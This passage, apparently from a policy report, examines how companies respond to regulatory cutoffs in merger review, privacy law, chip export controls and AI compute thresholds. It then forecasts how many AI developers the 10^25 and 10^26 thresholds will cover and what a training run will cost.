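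Evidence on innovation matters more for AI and is less settled. Morzenti (2023), in *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation*, finds that the higher cutoff allowed some mergers that helped innovation but harmed innovation overall. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* compares industries more and less exposed to the change over two decades. It links the change to more deals between firms in the same industry and more deals by repeat buyers, but the effects differ sharply between goods and services.

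### How an AI deal can escape review

The 2001 change strongly affected software. About 60% of American mergers between 1994 and 2011 had no published price, and Wollmann argues in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that companies often withheld the price to avoid attention. After 2001, packaged software had more same-industry deals without a published price than any other industry. Technology companies also benefit from a higher reporting threshold. In 2022, a buyer might not have had to report a deal below $404 million, compared with the usual $101 million, if the target's assets were mainly patents, trade secrets and similar property that doesn't appear in its accounts. The usual threshold has since risen to $134 million.

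An AI deal can also escape merger reporting because of its form. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the three founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot start-up, and bought a non-exclusive license to its models. According to press reports, Microsoft paid a total of about $650 million, more than five times the US reporting cutoff. But the reporting rules cover purchases of shares and assets, and hiring people or taking a non-exclusive license generally counts as neither. In June 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid review.

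The European Commission concluded that the agreements amounted to a merger, because Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's place in the market. But Inflection's revenue was below the level at which the companies would have had to notify regulators. Seven member states asked the Commission to review the deal anyway, under a policy it had introduced in 2021 to catch such purchases. In September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in another case that countries could not refer deals to the Commission if they had no power to review those deals themselves. The seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the matter.

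Britain's Competition and Markets Authority did review the Inflection deal, because British law also allows a review when the companies have a large enough share of a market. It agreed that the deal was a merger but cleared it because it found that Inflection was a weak competitor. The case shows that an important AI company can in effect change hands without review, but it doesn't show that this deal reduced competition.

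AI safety rules probably had nothing to do with the Inflection deal. Inflection had announced in late 2023 that it trained its largest model with about 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the EU's duties for such models did not begin until August 2025. Compliance would also have cost little relative to the deal, since $650 million would pay for 65 years of it at the $10 million a year assumed earlier.

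Deals like this could still weaken a revenue cutoff in a safety law. Suppose a developer with $450 million in revenue bought a rival with $100 million. California would count their combined revenue, which is above its $500 million cutoff, and apply its heavier duties the following year. If the developer instead hired the rival's researchers and licensed its model, the two companies would not be under common control, so their revenue would be counted separately and both would stay below the cutoff.

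### Privacy law and the vendors that websites dropped

American AI laws spare smaller developers most of the cost. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows what can happen when a law does not. Since May 2018, it has applied to almost every organization that handles Europeans' personal data. Those with fewer than 250 employees can skip some record-keeping, but they have no general exemption. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, so a small company could in principle be fined more than its annual turnover.

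Most websites rely on outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics and other services, and many of these vendors collect personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of vendors for European visitors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%.

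Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. If one company has half the market and five others have 10% each, the total is 3,000. That total would rise by about 17% if the leader grew from 50% to 56% and the others shrank equally.

*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, a larger study by Batikas, Bechtold, Peukert and colleagues, reached a similar result. It followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. Websites cut their connections to vendors even when they served visitors outside the EU and the law did not apply to them. Most vendors lost market share. In a later version of the study, the same team reports that Google also lost business, but less than its rivals, so its share of advertising and analytics increased. For example, if Google's connections fell from 50 to 48 and its rivals' from 50 to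 40, Google's share would rise from 50% to almost 55%.

Johnson and colleagues found that vendor use and overall concentration had both returned to about their earlier levels by the end of 2018, roughly seven months after the law took effect. However, the increase in concentration persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators watched most closely. Peukert and co-authors' data also end around late 2018, so they can't show whether Google kept its gains.

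### Why the effect faded

People often cite the 17% figure to argue that regulation helps big companies. Whether it supports that claim depends on why websites preferred large vendors and why most later relaxed that preference.

Johnson and colleagues found that the increase in market concentration came mainly from vendors that used personal data, and from the growing relative share of vendors owned by Google and Facebook. Consent requests did not explain the increase, despite a theory that they favor large companies because people may agree more readily to share data with a name they know. An earlier version of the study found that websites facing larger penalties dropped more vendors. This suggests that website owners feared being held responsible for a vendor's mistakes and trusted large vendors more. Small vendors may therefore have lost business even if they could afford to comply.

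The rebound could mean that small vendors had adapted and won back their customers, so the increase in concentration was temporary. It could also mean that websites stopped worrying about enforcement when regulators issued few fines. Concentration stayed higher in advertising, which favors the second explanation because regulators were paying attention to advertising and websites had the most reason to stay careful there. If so, stricter enforcement could have made the increase larger and more lasting. The evidence isn't conclusive, because advertising vendors also use more personal data than most and may have found it harder to comply.

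### Apps that left or never arrived

After the GDPR took effect, website vendors mostly lost customers, but many app developers left the market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It estimates that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to exit, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

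The loss of new apps may matter more than the closure of existing ones. When an app with few users closes, few people are affected. But nobody can predict which new apps will become popular, so halving the number of new apps also removes some that would have succeeded. In the study's model of the app market, the GDPR eventually reduces both app use and the benefit to users by about a third.

These effects are large, and the estimates depend heavily on timing. Almost any app in the store could reach European users, so it is hard to find a comparison group unaffected by the law. Google's changes to its store in the same period could explain part of the decline. The estimated loss to users also leaves out the value of better privacy, and some of the apps that disappeared may have made their money from data collection that the law was meant to stop.

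These developers also had unusually little to lose by leaving the market. Many apps are made by one person who earns little from them and may prefer withdrawing an app to reading a long regulation. A company that has spent $70 million on a training run will not leave so readily, although it might withhold a model from one region for a time. The closest parallel in AI is the hobbyist or small company that modifies an open-weight model, and current cutoffs exempt nearly all of them.

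### Telling the causes apart in AI

Each case supports a different mechanism, and each would leave different traces among AI developers:

| Mechanism | Best evidence | What it would look like in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs or legal risk favor large suppliers | Privacy law, though the overall effect on vendors faded within months | Smaller developers lose customers or launch fewer models after a law takes effect |
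| Companies merge to spread a fixed cost | Banks at $10 billion | Developers close to $500 million in revenue buy rivals more often and combine their safety and audit teams |
| Deals escape review | The higher reporting cutoff of 2001 | More licenses and group hirings between direct competitors, and fewer once an authority can review them |

The two versions of the first mechanism have opposite effects on exempt companies. If the harm comes from the fixed cost, a developer with $550 million in revenue should do worse than a similar one with $450 million, which is exempt. If it comes from customers' fear of buying from an unaudited supplier, the exempt developer should do worse. Large buyers' contracts often list the documents a supplier must provide, so they would help show which is happening. Illinois will be a good place to look once its audits begin.

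Mergers to spread the cost seem the least likely of the three in AI. A bank near the $10 billion threshold can buy one of many ordinary competitors. An AI developer near the $500 million threshold has few to choose from and much stronger reasons to buy one, such as gaining its researchers, chips and customers. A saving of up to $10 million a year would rarely decide a deal worth billions, but it could be decisive for two slow-growing companies already considering a merger.

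AI development would probably become more concentrated even without regulation. At the 2024 prices cited earlier, computing for a training run of 10^27 operations would cost about $700 million, or 70 times the assumed yearly cost of compliance. If small developers fall behind in 2027, the price of chips will be a more obvious explanation than New York's new reporting duties. A fair test of the law's effect would compare covered developers with similar exempt ones and check whether the gap between them opened when the duties began or was already growing.

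There are so few frontier developers that researchers will have to rely more on documents than on statistics. In 2020, the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to list their acquisitions over the previous decade. The companies disclosed hundreds of deals that they had not been required to report. A similar order to AI developers could also cover licenses, group hirings and the documents that executives saw when they approved each deal. Those documents would show whether anyone had mentioned a safety audit or a merger filing, or had discussed only the talent.

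## What has happened at technical cutoffs in AI

Since 2022, Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned its AI chips to fall just below American export limits. Chips have public specifications, so anyone can see how close each one is to the limits. Training runs are much harder to study because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used. Outside estimates are too rough to show whether any developer is stopping just short of the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

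### Chips built to the limit

The United States first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. A chip needed a license only if it reached two limits, one on processing and one on data transfer. The processing score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The limit was 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The data transfer limit was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) between the chip and other chips. Large models need thousands of chips working together, so slow links hold back training.

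Nvidia's leading chip at the time, the A100, reached both cutoffs. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was almost identical except for its link speed of 400 GB/s, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. It then adapted the newer H100 in a similar way to make the H800. TechPowerUp (2023) reported that one H800 model had half the H100's link speed. Intel also adapted a chip for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*. All of this was lawful avoidance, and Nvidia said openly that the A800 met the government's "clear test" (quoted in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*).

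Nvidia responded faster than officials had expected. *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), testimony to a congressional committee, reports that they thought a special chip for China would take years to design, and that Chinese customers would have to use a much weaker chip from 2017 in the meantime. But Nvidia designs its chips so that it can switch off faulty parts and still sell the rest. It made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s to slow their links to other chips.

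The government knew by December 2022 that the limits were not working as intended, but did not change them until October 2023. Over roughly that period, Nvidia's total sales to China exceeded $9 billion. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s. Allen cites evidence that its engineers had designed many of their methods to cope with slow links.

### Why regulators kept changing the measure

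In October 2023, the government dropped the link speed test and added one for density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that buyers could otherwise combine several small chips to match one restricted chip. Suppose a chip of 800 square millimeters scores 16,000 and so has a density of 20. If it were split into four equal chips, each would score 4,000, below the old limit of 4,800, but would still have a density of 20.

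By 9 November, Nvidia had samples of a new chip, the H20. It has a processing score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, below the nearest limits of 2,400 and 3.2. Its density is low because it is the same size as the H100 but has about 15% of the processing score. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" and reported that one of the new chips for China ran language models over 20% faster than the H100. The speed of running a finished model depends mostly on how fast the chip can read its memory, which the new rule did not limit.

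In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two (company filing, reproduced in TipRanks, 2025). This time, Nvidia did not produce another version. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company could not reduce the H20 further to comply, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Takes $4.5B Inventory Charge Due to Chip Trade Policy*.

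| Date | What the rule measured | Response or chip affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing score of 4,800 and link speed of 600 GB/s, both required | A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Score of 4,800; or 2,400 with a density of 1.6; or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | H20, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9 |
| April 2025 | The H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination | No new version of the H20 |
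| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses below a score of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 GB/s, for chips already on sale in the United States | Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, both existing products |
| November 2026 | Location and ownership of overseas data centers, in addition to the chip | Too early to tell |

Redesigning a chip cost very little compared with the sales it protected. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales in the quarter when the license requirement arrived, and a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. If adapting the chip had cost $100 million, that would have been about 2% of that quarter's H20 sales. An AI developer close to 10^26 operations has much less at stake, because crossing the threshold doesn't close a market to it, and the $10 million a year assumed earlier for compliance is about a thousandth of Nvidia's yearly sales to China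 at the time. The chip controls show that a company can design precisely to a technical limit when the reward is large enough, but they are a poor guide to how often AI developers will do so.

When the government banned the chip versions that had been legal to sell to China, some buyers turned to smuggling. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that large operations were moving H100s into China by early 2024. Some smugglers deceived inspectors by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. Demand for AI chips was also growing quickly, so the new limits may not have been the only cause of the smuggling.

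### The chip rules in late 2026

The US government changed its policy several times after April 2025. It approved limited sales of the H20 chip, but Chinese regulators then banned imports of it, apparently to help domestic producers, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). President Trump also refused to allow exports of the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip.

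In January 2026, the US government began considering licenses to export considerably stronger chips to China, under conditions set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American customers. Tom's Hardware observed that this effectively rules out chips made only for China.

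AMD's MI325X scores 20,800, 1% below the new limit, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. Unlike the A800, the MI325X was already on sale when the limit was set, and the rule names it as an example of a chip that qualifies. A product may therefore fall just below a cutoff because regulators set the cutoff to include it.

The January rule may also favor the largest chipmakers, as Tom's Hardware argued in a separate analysis. Because a company can ship to China only half as many chips of a given model as it has sold to American customers, one that has sold a million could ship up to 500,000. A start-up that has sold 10,000 could ship 5,000, and one with no American customers could ship none. However, linking exports to domestic sales also makes it hard to get around the rule by redesigning a chip.

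Chinese companies could also avoid the limits by renting time in another country on the best chips, which they could not legally buy, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). A rule meant to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires sellers and data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It also requires new licenses for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

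That same week, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping its H-series chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in its third quarter (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). The company did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

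### Whether training runs bunch below the cutoffs

The best public data on training runs comes from the research group Epoch AI, which has listed 33 models that it thinks were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It gives a figure for 25 of them:

| Estimated training compute | Models |
|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 1.6 to 1.8 × 10^25 | 3 |
| 2.1 to 3.8 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 5.0 to 6.4 × 10^25 | 4 |
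| 6.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 0 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 |

These figures show no bunching below 10^26. The largest estimate below that threshold is 6.4 × 10^25, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The two above it are 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 and 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, an estimate Epoch AI calls speculative.

The European cutoff of 10^25 is harder to assess because the main list leaves out models that Epoch AI thinks fall below it. Six models are just above the cutoff, which is the opposite of what avoidance would produce. Epoch AI also counts 22 models that are probably below the cutoff but could be above it. If all 22 were between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25, they would far outnumber the nine models estimated to be between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25, and this would look like bunching. But Epoch AI grouped the 22 together because it knows too little about them, so they could be much further from the cutoff.

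Even a strong response by developers might not show up in data this rough. When a developer publishes no details of a training run, Epoch AI often estimates the compute from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. If ten developers each stopped at 0.95 × 10^25 to avoid the European rule, errors of that size would spread the estimates from 4.3 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25, and they would no longer show a cluster just below the threshold.

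Two entries show how uncertain a model's position relative to the cutoffs can be. Epoch AI calculates from Anthropic's comments about cost that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, a range that covers almost the entire gap between the European and American cutoffs. Inflection's comparison of Inflection-2.5 with GPT-4 implied 8.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European cutoff. Epoch AI raised this estimate to 10^25 because the model outperformed an earlier one that had used that much.

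Another problem is that the list ends in mid-2025, before the EU's duties for these models began that August and before California's law took effect in January 2026. It can serve as a baseline for later comparisons, although some developers may have adjusted to the rules in advance.

President Biden's reporting order, in force from late 2023 until January 2025, applied while developers were training some of these models. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have exceeded the order's cutoff of 10^26 operations, came out in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump revoked the order. xAI must have done most of the training while the order was in force, because a run of Grok-3's estimated size would take more than four months even with 100,000 chips sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second each.

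### Three reasons for a run below the line

A training run may fall below a cutoff because the developer wanted to avoid the rule, had better methods, or spent the computing elsewhere. A developer trying to avoid the rule would probably stop just below the line, since using even less computing would make the model worse with no legal benefit. A run that used better methods could fall anywhere below the line. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate of shared progress, a model that would have taken 2 × 10^26 operations in early 2023 would have needed about 2.7 × 10^25 by late 2024. That would put it far below the American cutoff, even if its developer was not trying to avoid the rule, but still above the European one.

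Better methods are also the more likely explanation for the Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 as below 10^26. Keeping them below that threshold would spare Anthropic few legal obligations, because its larger models already bring it under California's law and any Claude model above 10^25 still comes under the European presumption. A smaller developer with only one model near 10^26 would have a stronger motive to stay below the threshold, because doing so would keep it out of the American laws altogether.

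Moving computing from pre-training to later training doesn't help a developer avoid these laws, because both count toward the legal total. But it can mislead outsiders. If a developer uses 0.6 × 10^26 operations for each, someone who estimates the total from the model's size and training data will count only the pre-training and conclude that the model is exempt. Some runs that appear to be below a cutoff may therefore be above it.

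Computing used to run a model after training doesn't count toward the legal total. A developer could train with 0.9 × 10^26 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^26 and let the model reason for longer before it answers. But companies also have good commercial reasons to invest in this kind of computing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An increase like this after a law takes effect is therefore weak evidence of avoidance, unless it is largest among developers close to the cutoff.

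### Products delayed in or withheld from the EU

A company can also respond to a law by launching a product later in one region or not at all. Several AI products reached Europeans late between 2023 and 2025, but the best-known cases involved privacy or competition law:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main reason given | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Missed the wide international launch of May 2023 and arrived in July | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information first | GDPR |
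| Meta's AI assistant | Paused in June 2024 and launched in March 2025 with fewer features | Ireland's regulator asked Meta to delay training on users' posts | GDPR |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | License has excluded EU residents and companies since September 2024 | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment, especially for training on Europeans' data | Mainly GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Missed the American launch of October 2024 and arrived in spring 2025 | Duties to work with rivals' products might weaken privacy and security | Digital Markets Act |

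None of these delays is evidence that developers were responding to the 10^25 cutoff, and all began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. Meta's choices suggest that the cutoff was not the cause. It offered Europeans Llama 3.1-405B, a text model that Epoch AI estimates at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Two months later, it withheld a much smaller image model with 11 billion parameters, built on a text model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. If the cutoff had been the reason, Meta would have had more reason to withhold the larger model.

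The companies' explanations for the delays may be incomplete. Apple was arguing with the European Commission over the Digital Markets Act, and blaming the law for a delay put public pressure on the Commission. A company may also launch late because it has not finished translating or testing a product. For the two delays that involved the Irish regulator, the regulator can at least confirm that a legal dispute existed.

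The Apple case involves a cutoff based on the size of the company. The Digital Markets Act applies to very large platforms, which the Commission identifies mainly by their revenue or market value and their number of users. Smaller phone makers could launch similar features without the Act's duties. The cutoff held back one of the world's largest companies, though only for about five months. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a start-up that wanted to train on Europeans' posts would have faced many of the same questions as Meta.

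### Who answers for a modified model

In the EU, the Commission's guidelines set a separate cutoff for companies that build on another developer's model. A company that uses more than a third of the original training compute to modify a model normally becomes the provider of the new version, but its duties are limited to what it changed. For example, it adds information about its new training data to the existing documentation. If the original model carries systemic risk, the company also takes on the heavier duties for such models.

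Because the line depends on the size of the original, a company can do much more to a large model than to a small one before it becomes responsible. The table uses the 2024 price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations:

| Original model | Modification | Approximate cost | Share of original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | $2.1 million | 8% | No |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | $10.5 million | 39% | Yes |
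| 7.2 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 | $210,000 | 42% | Yes |

The company that spends $210,000 becomes a provider, while the one that spends $2.1 million on a far more powerful model does not. That provider has to complete only the basic paperwork, so its extra burden is modest, but the rule still gives companies some reason to start from the largest model available.

If the original developer keeps its training compute secret and the company modifying the model can't estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 operations if the original model carries systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 if it does not. This threshold can be much stricter than the normal test. For an original model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a company that knew the total could use up to 10^26 on a modification, but one that could not know or estimate it would reach the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24.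 A developer that discloses its training compute can therefore let its customers use more compute on modifications before they cross the threshold.

When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to pass the one-third threshold. If Epoch AI is right that OpenAI used reasoning training to turn GPT-4o into o1 with less than a tenth of the original pre-training compute, another company that made the same improvement would not have become a provider. A series of modifications could also take a model past 10^25 FLOP without any company passing the one-third threshold. For example, a model that starts at 6 × 10^24 FLOP would end just over 10^25 if two companies in turn each added 30% to the running total. The Commission could still designate the final model as carrying systemic risk, but it would first have to find out about it.

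### What disclosure would allow a real test

The chip controls were easy to study because specifications are public and anyone with a chip can measure it. The January 2026 chip rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment, and the exporter to explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. A similar rule for AI would require developers to have their compute totals checked and to explain any large difference between the planned run and the actual one.

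To know how many training runs stopped just short of a cutoff, regulators would need compute totals for runs on both sides of it, because a list of covered models leaves out the ones below. The EU is in the best position to collect these totals. Its AI Office can ask any provider of a general-purpose model for technical documentation that includes training compute, even if the model is below 10^25 FLOP. California doesn't require developers to include training compute in their transparency reports.

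Each total should list the computing used for pre-training, later training and generating synthetic data separately, and explain how it was counted. Developers would also need to report roughly how much computing the model uses per answer, so that researchers could tell whether developers had shifted computing from training to use. Companies may reasonably object that exact figures would help their competitors. A regulator could keep those figures confidential and publish only the number of training runs in each narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 × 10^26 and 0.9 to 1.0 × 10^26.

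With accurate totals, even a few runs could be informative. If 30 runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, on average fewer than one would fall between 0.9 × 10^26 and 10^26. Three or more would land there by chance only about 3% of the time, and five or more less than 0.1% of the time. Five runs in that band would be strong evidence of a response to the cutoff if developers had no technical reason to choose that size and had not favored it before the law.

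## How many developers a fixed cutoff will cover, and at what cost

David Sacks warned that a cutoff of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That depends on how many companies will be able to afford a training run of that size. The harm to small companies depends on what the law requires them to pay for. According to a 2025 forecast, about 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, though most could come from a dozen large developers. Around then, a start-up that spends $50 million a year should be able to afford such a run. Publishing a safety framework would cost it little, but a yearly audit and a security team could take about a quarter of its budget.

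### Forecasts of large models

Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models developers will have released above each cutoff in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They first project AI's total computing use, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running finished models. They then divide the training share among models of different sizes, based on the pattern in past years. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of the computing used for training.

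Suppose developers use 10^27 operations in a year to train released models, and the largest run takes a fifth of that, or 2 × 10^26. Models between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 would share about 9 × 10^26 operations, enough for 12 models averaging 7.5 × 10^25. Nobody knows what share the largest run will take, so Kumar and Manning draw it at random, mostly from between 5% and 50%. They vary other uncertain figures too and repeat the calculation 1,000 times. The table gives their median for the total number of models released by each date, with the range that contains 90% of the results:

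| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of new models above 10^25 also grows, from 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028 in the median forecast. A cutoff that covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date would instead cover 14 to 16 new models a year, although the 90% ranges span 6 to 35.

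Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from investment in the largest training run and reaches a similar result. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts extend trends in the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

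The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites the Epoch AI projection to argue that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. It calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

### From models to developers

The forecast for 10^25 has been fairly accurate so far. Epoch AI's count rose from 24 models at the end of 2024 to 33 by the middle of 2025. At that pace it would have reached 42 by December, close to the forecast of 45.

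The forecast for 10^26 may be too high. It put the count at seven models by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI had listed only two by the middle of that year, one of them speculative. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 also suggests a lower count. But secrecy about training compute makes any current total unreliable. Epoch AI considers its most speculative compute figures accurate only to within a factor of 30, so a model listed at 10^26 could have taken anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 operations.

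Neither forecast gives a number of companies. The 33 models on the 2025 list came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Half of the 12 were large companies such as Meta, Huawei and the oil producer Aramco, and the others had each raised hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so none was an ordinary start-up. The European think tank interface reports that the drafters of the EU's code of practice, which explains how providers can comply with the AI Act, expected its safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at a time. The 12 developers on the 2025 list would fall within that range.

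If the same 12 developers each released three new models a year above 10^25, the total would reach about 159 by the end of 2028, which is almost all of Kumar and Manning's median forecast. But the number of developers has grown since December 2023, when The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) counted only two above 10^25.

The forecasts are also most likely to miss small developers, because the database focuses on notable models, such as those that set records or have a million users. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 operations, the EU's lowest cutoff, but considered only 156 of them notable. By late 2028, a model at 10^25 may use a thousandth as many operations as the largest models. If the database omits the same share of models above 10^25 then, the true count will be about 340 instead of 165.

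Coverage can spread quickly once a cutoff falls far behind the frontier. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) confirmed 81 models above the EU's lowest cutoff, 10^23 FLOP, as of April 2024. Epoch AI knew of about four times as many 14 months later, though better tracking may explain part of the increase.

Most start-ups will stay outside the American laws because they don't train large models. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that under New York's amended act, a company that only uses, licenses, hosts or builds applications on another developer's model is not a frontier developer. Sacks's prediction would come true only if many more start-ups began training their own large models.

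### The falling price of a training run

The cost of a training run can be estimated from the speed and rental price of the chips. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it uses 40% of that capacity for useful work, it completes about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million.

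Other figures suggest that this price is about right. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations assumed a low rental price. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a cost of $41 million for GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. That is about $20 million for 10^25, on older chips. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. Epoch AI estimates from the model's test scores that training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $50 million at the price in the previous paragraph.

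Two published trends give a range for how quickly the price will fall. Heim and Koessler reported that the computing a dollar buys was doubling roughly every two years, which cuts the price of a given run by 29% a year. Kumar and Manning cite a forecast that chips will become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If chips themselves cost the same, the price of a run would fall by 39% a year. Starting from $2 an hour at the end of 2026, the two rates give these prices:

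| End of year | 10^25, slower fall | 10^25, faster fall | 10^26, slower fall | 10^26, faster fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $14 million | $14 million | $140 million | $140 million |
| 2028 | $7 million | $5 million | $70 million | $51 million |
| 2030 | $3.5 million | $1.9 million | $35 million | $19 million |
| 2032 | $1.7 million | $0.7 million | $17 million | $7 million |

Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90% of a model's cost comes before the final training run, so a start-up that spends $50 million a year might have $5 million for the run itself. It could reach 10^25 at the end of 2028 if prices fall quickly, or at the end of 2029 if they fall slowly. It would reach 10^26 between 2033 and 2036. A start-up that put half its budget into the final run could already pass 10^25. Shortages of chips or electricity could delay these dates.

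Meanwhile, the cost of competing at the frontier is rising. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of the largest runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. Costs are rising even as computing gets cheaper because developers are using much more of it. The compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the total cost rises about 3.5-fold.

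Sacks is therefore probably right that a cutoff of 10^25, used alone, will reach fairly ordinary start-ups within a few years. He is also right that these start-ups will use far less compute than the leaders. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, developers will have released three models above 10^28 by the end of 2028, each using at least a thousand times the compute of a model that has just crossed 10^25.

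### Cheaper computing and better methods

Cheaper chips can carry a start-up over a compute cutoff, but better training methods do not, because they let it reach the same capability with fewer operations. Research cited earlier found that better methods had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 a year. If that rate continues and chip prices fall at the faster rate, two years make a large difference:

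| | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that $5 million buys | 3.6 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Operations needed for the capability of a 2026 model at 10^25 | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Cost of that capability | $14 million | $0.8 million |

A company that keeps spending $5 million on each run will be close to the cutoff by the end of 2028, whether or not its methods improve. But a company that only wants the capability in the table will fall further below the cutoff each year, because it will need less compute. Better methods might still lead some developers to do larger runs by making models more profitable, but it would be the extra spending that put them over the cutoff.

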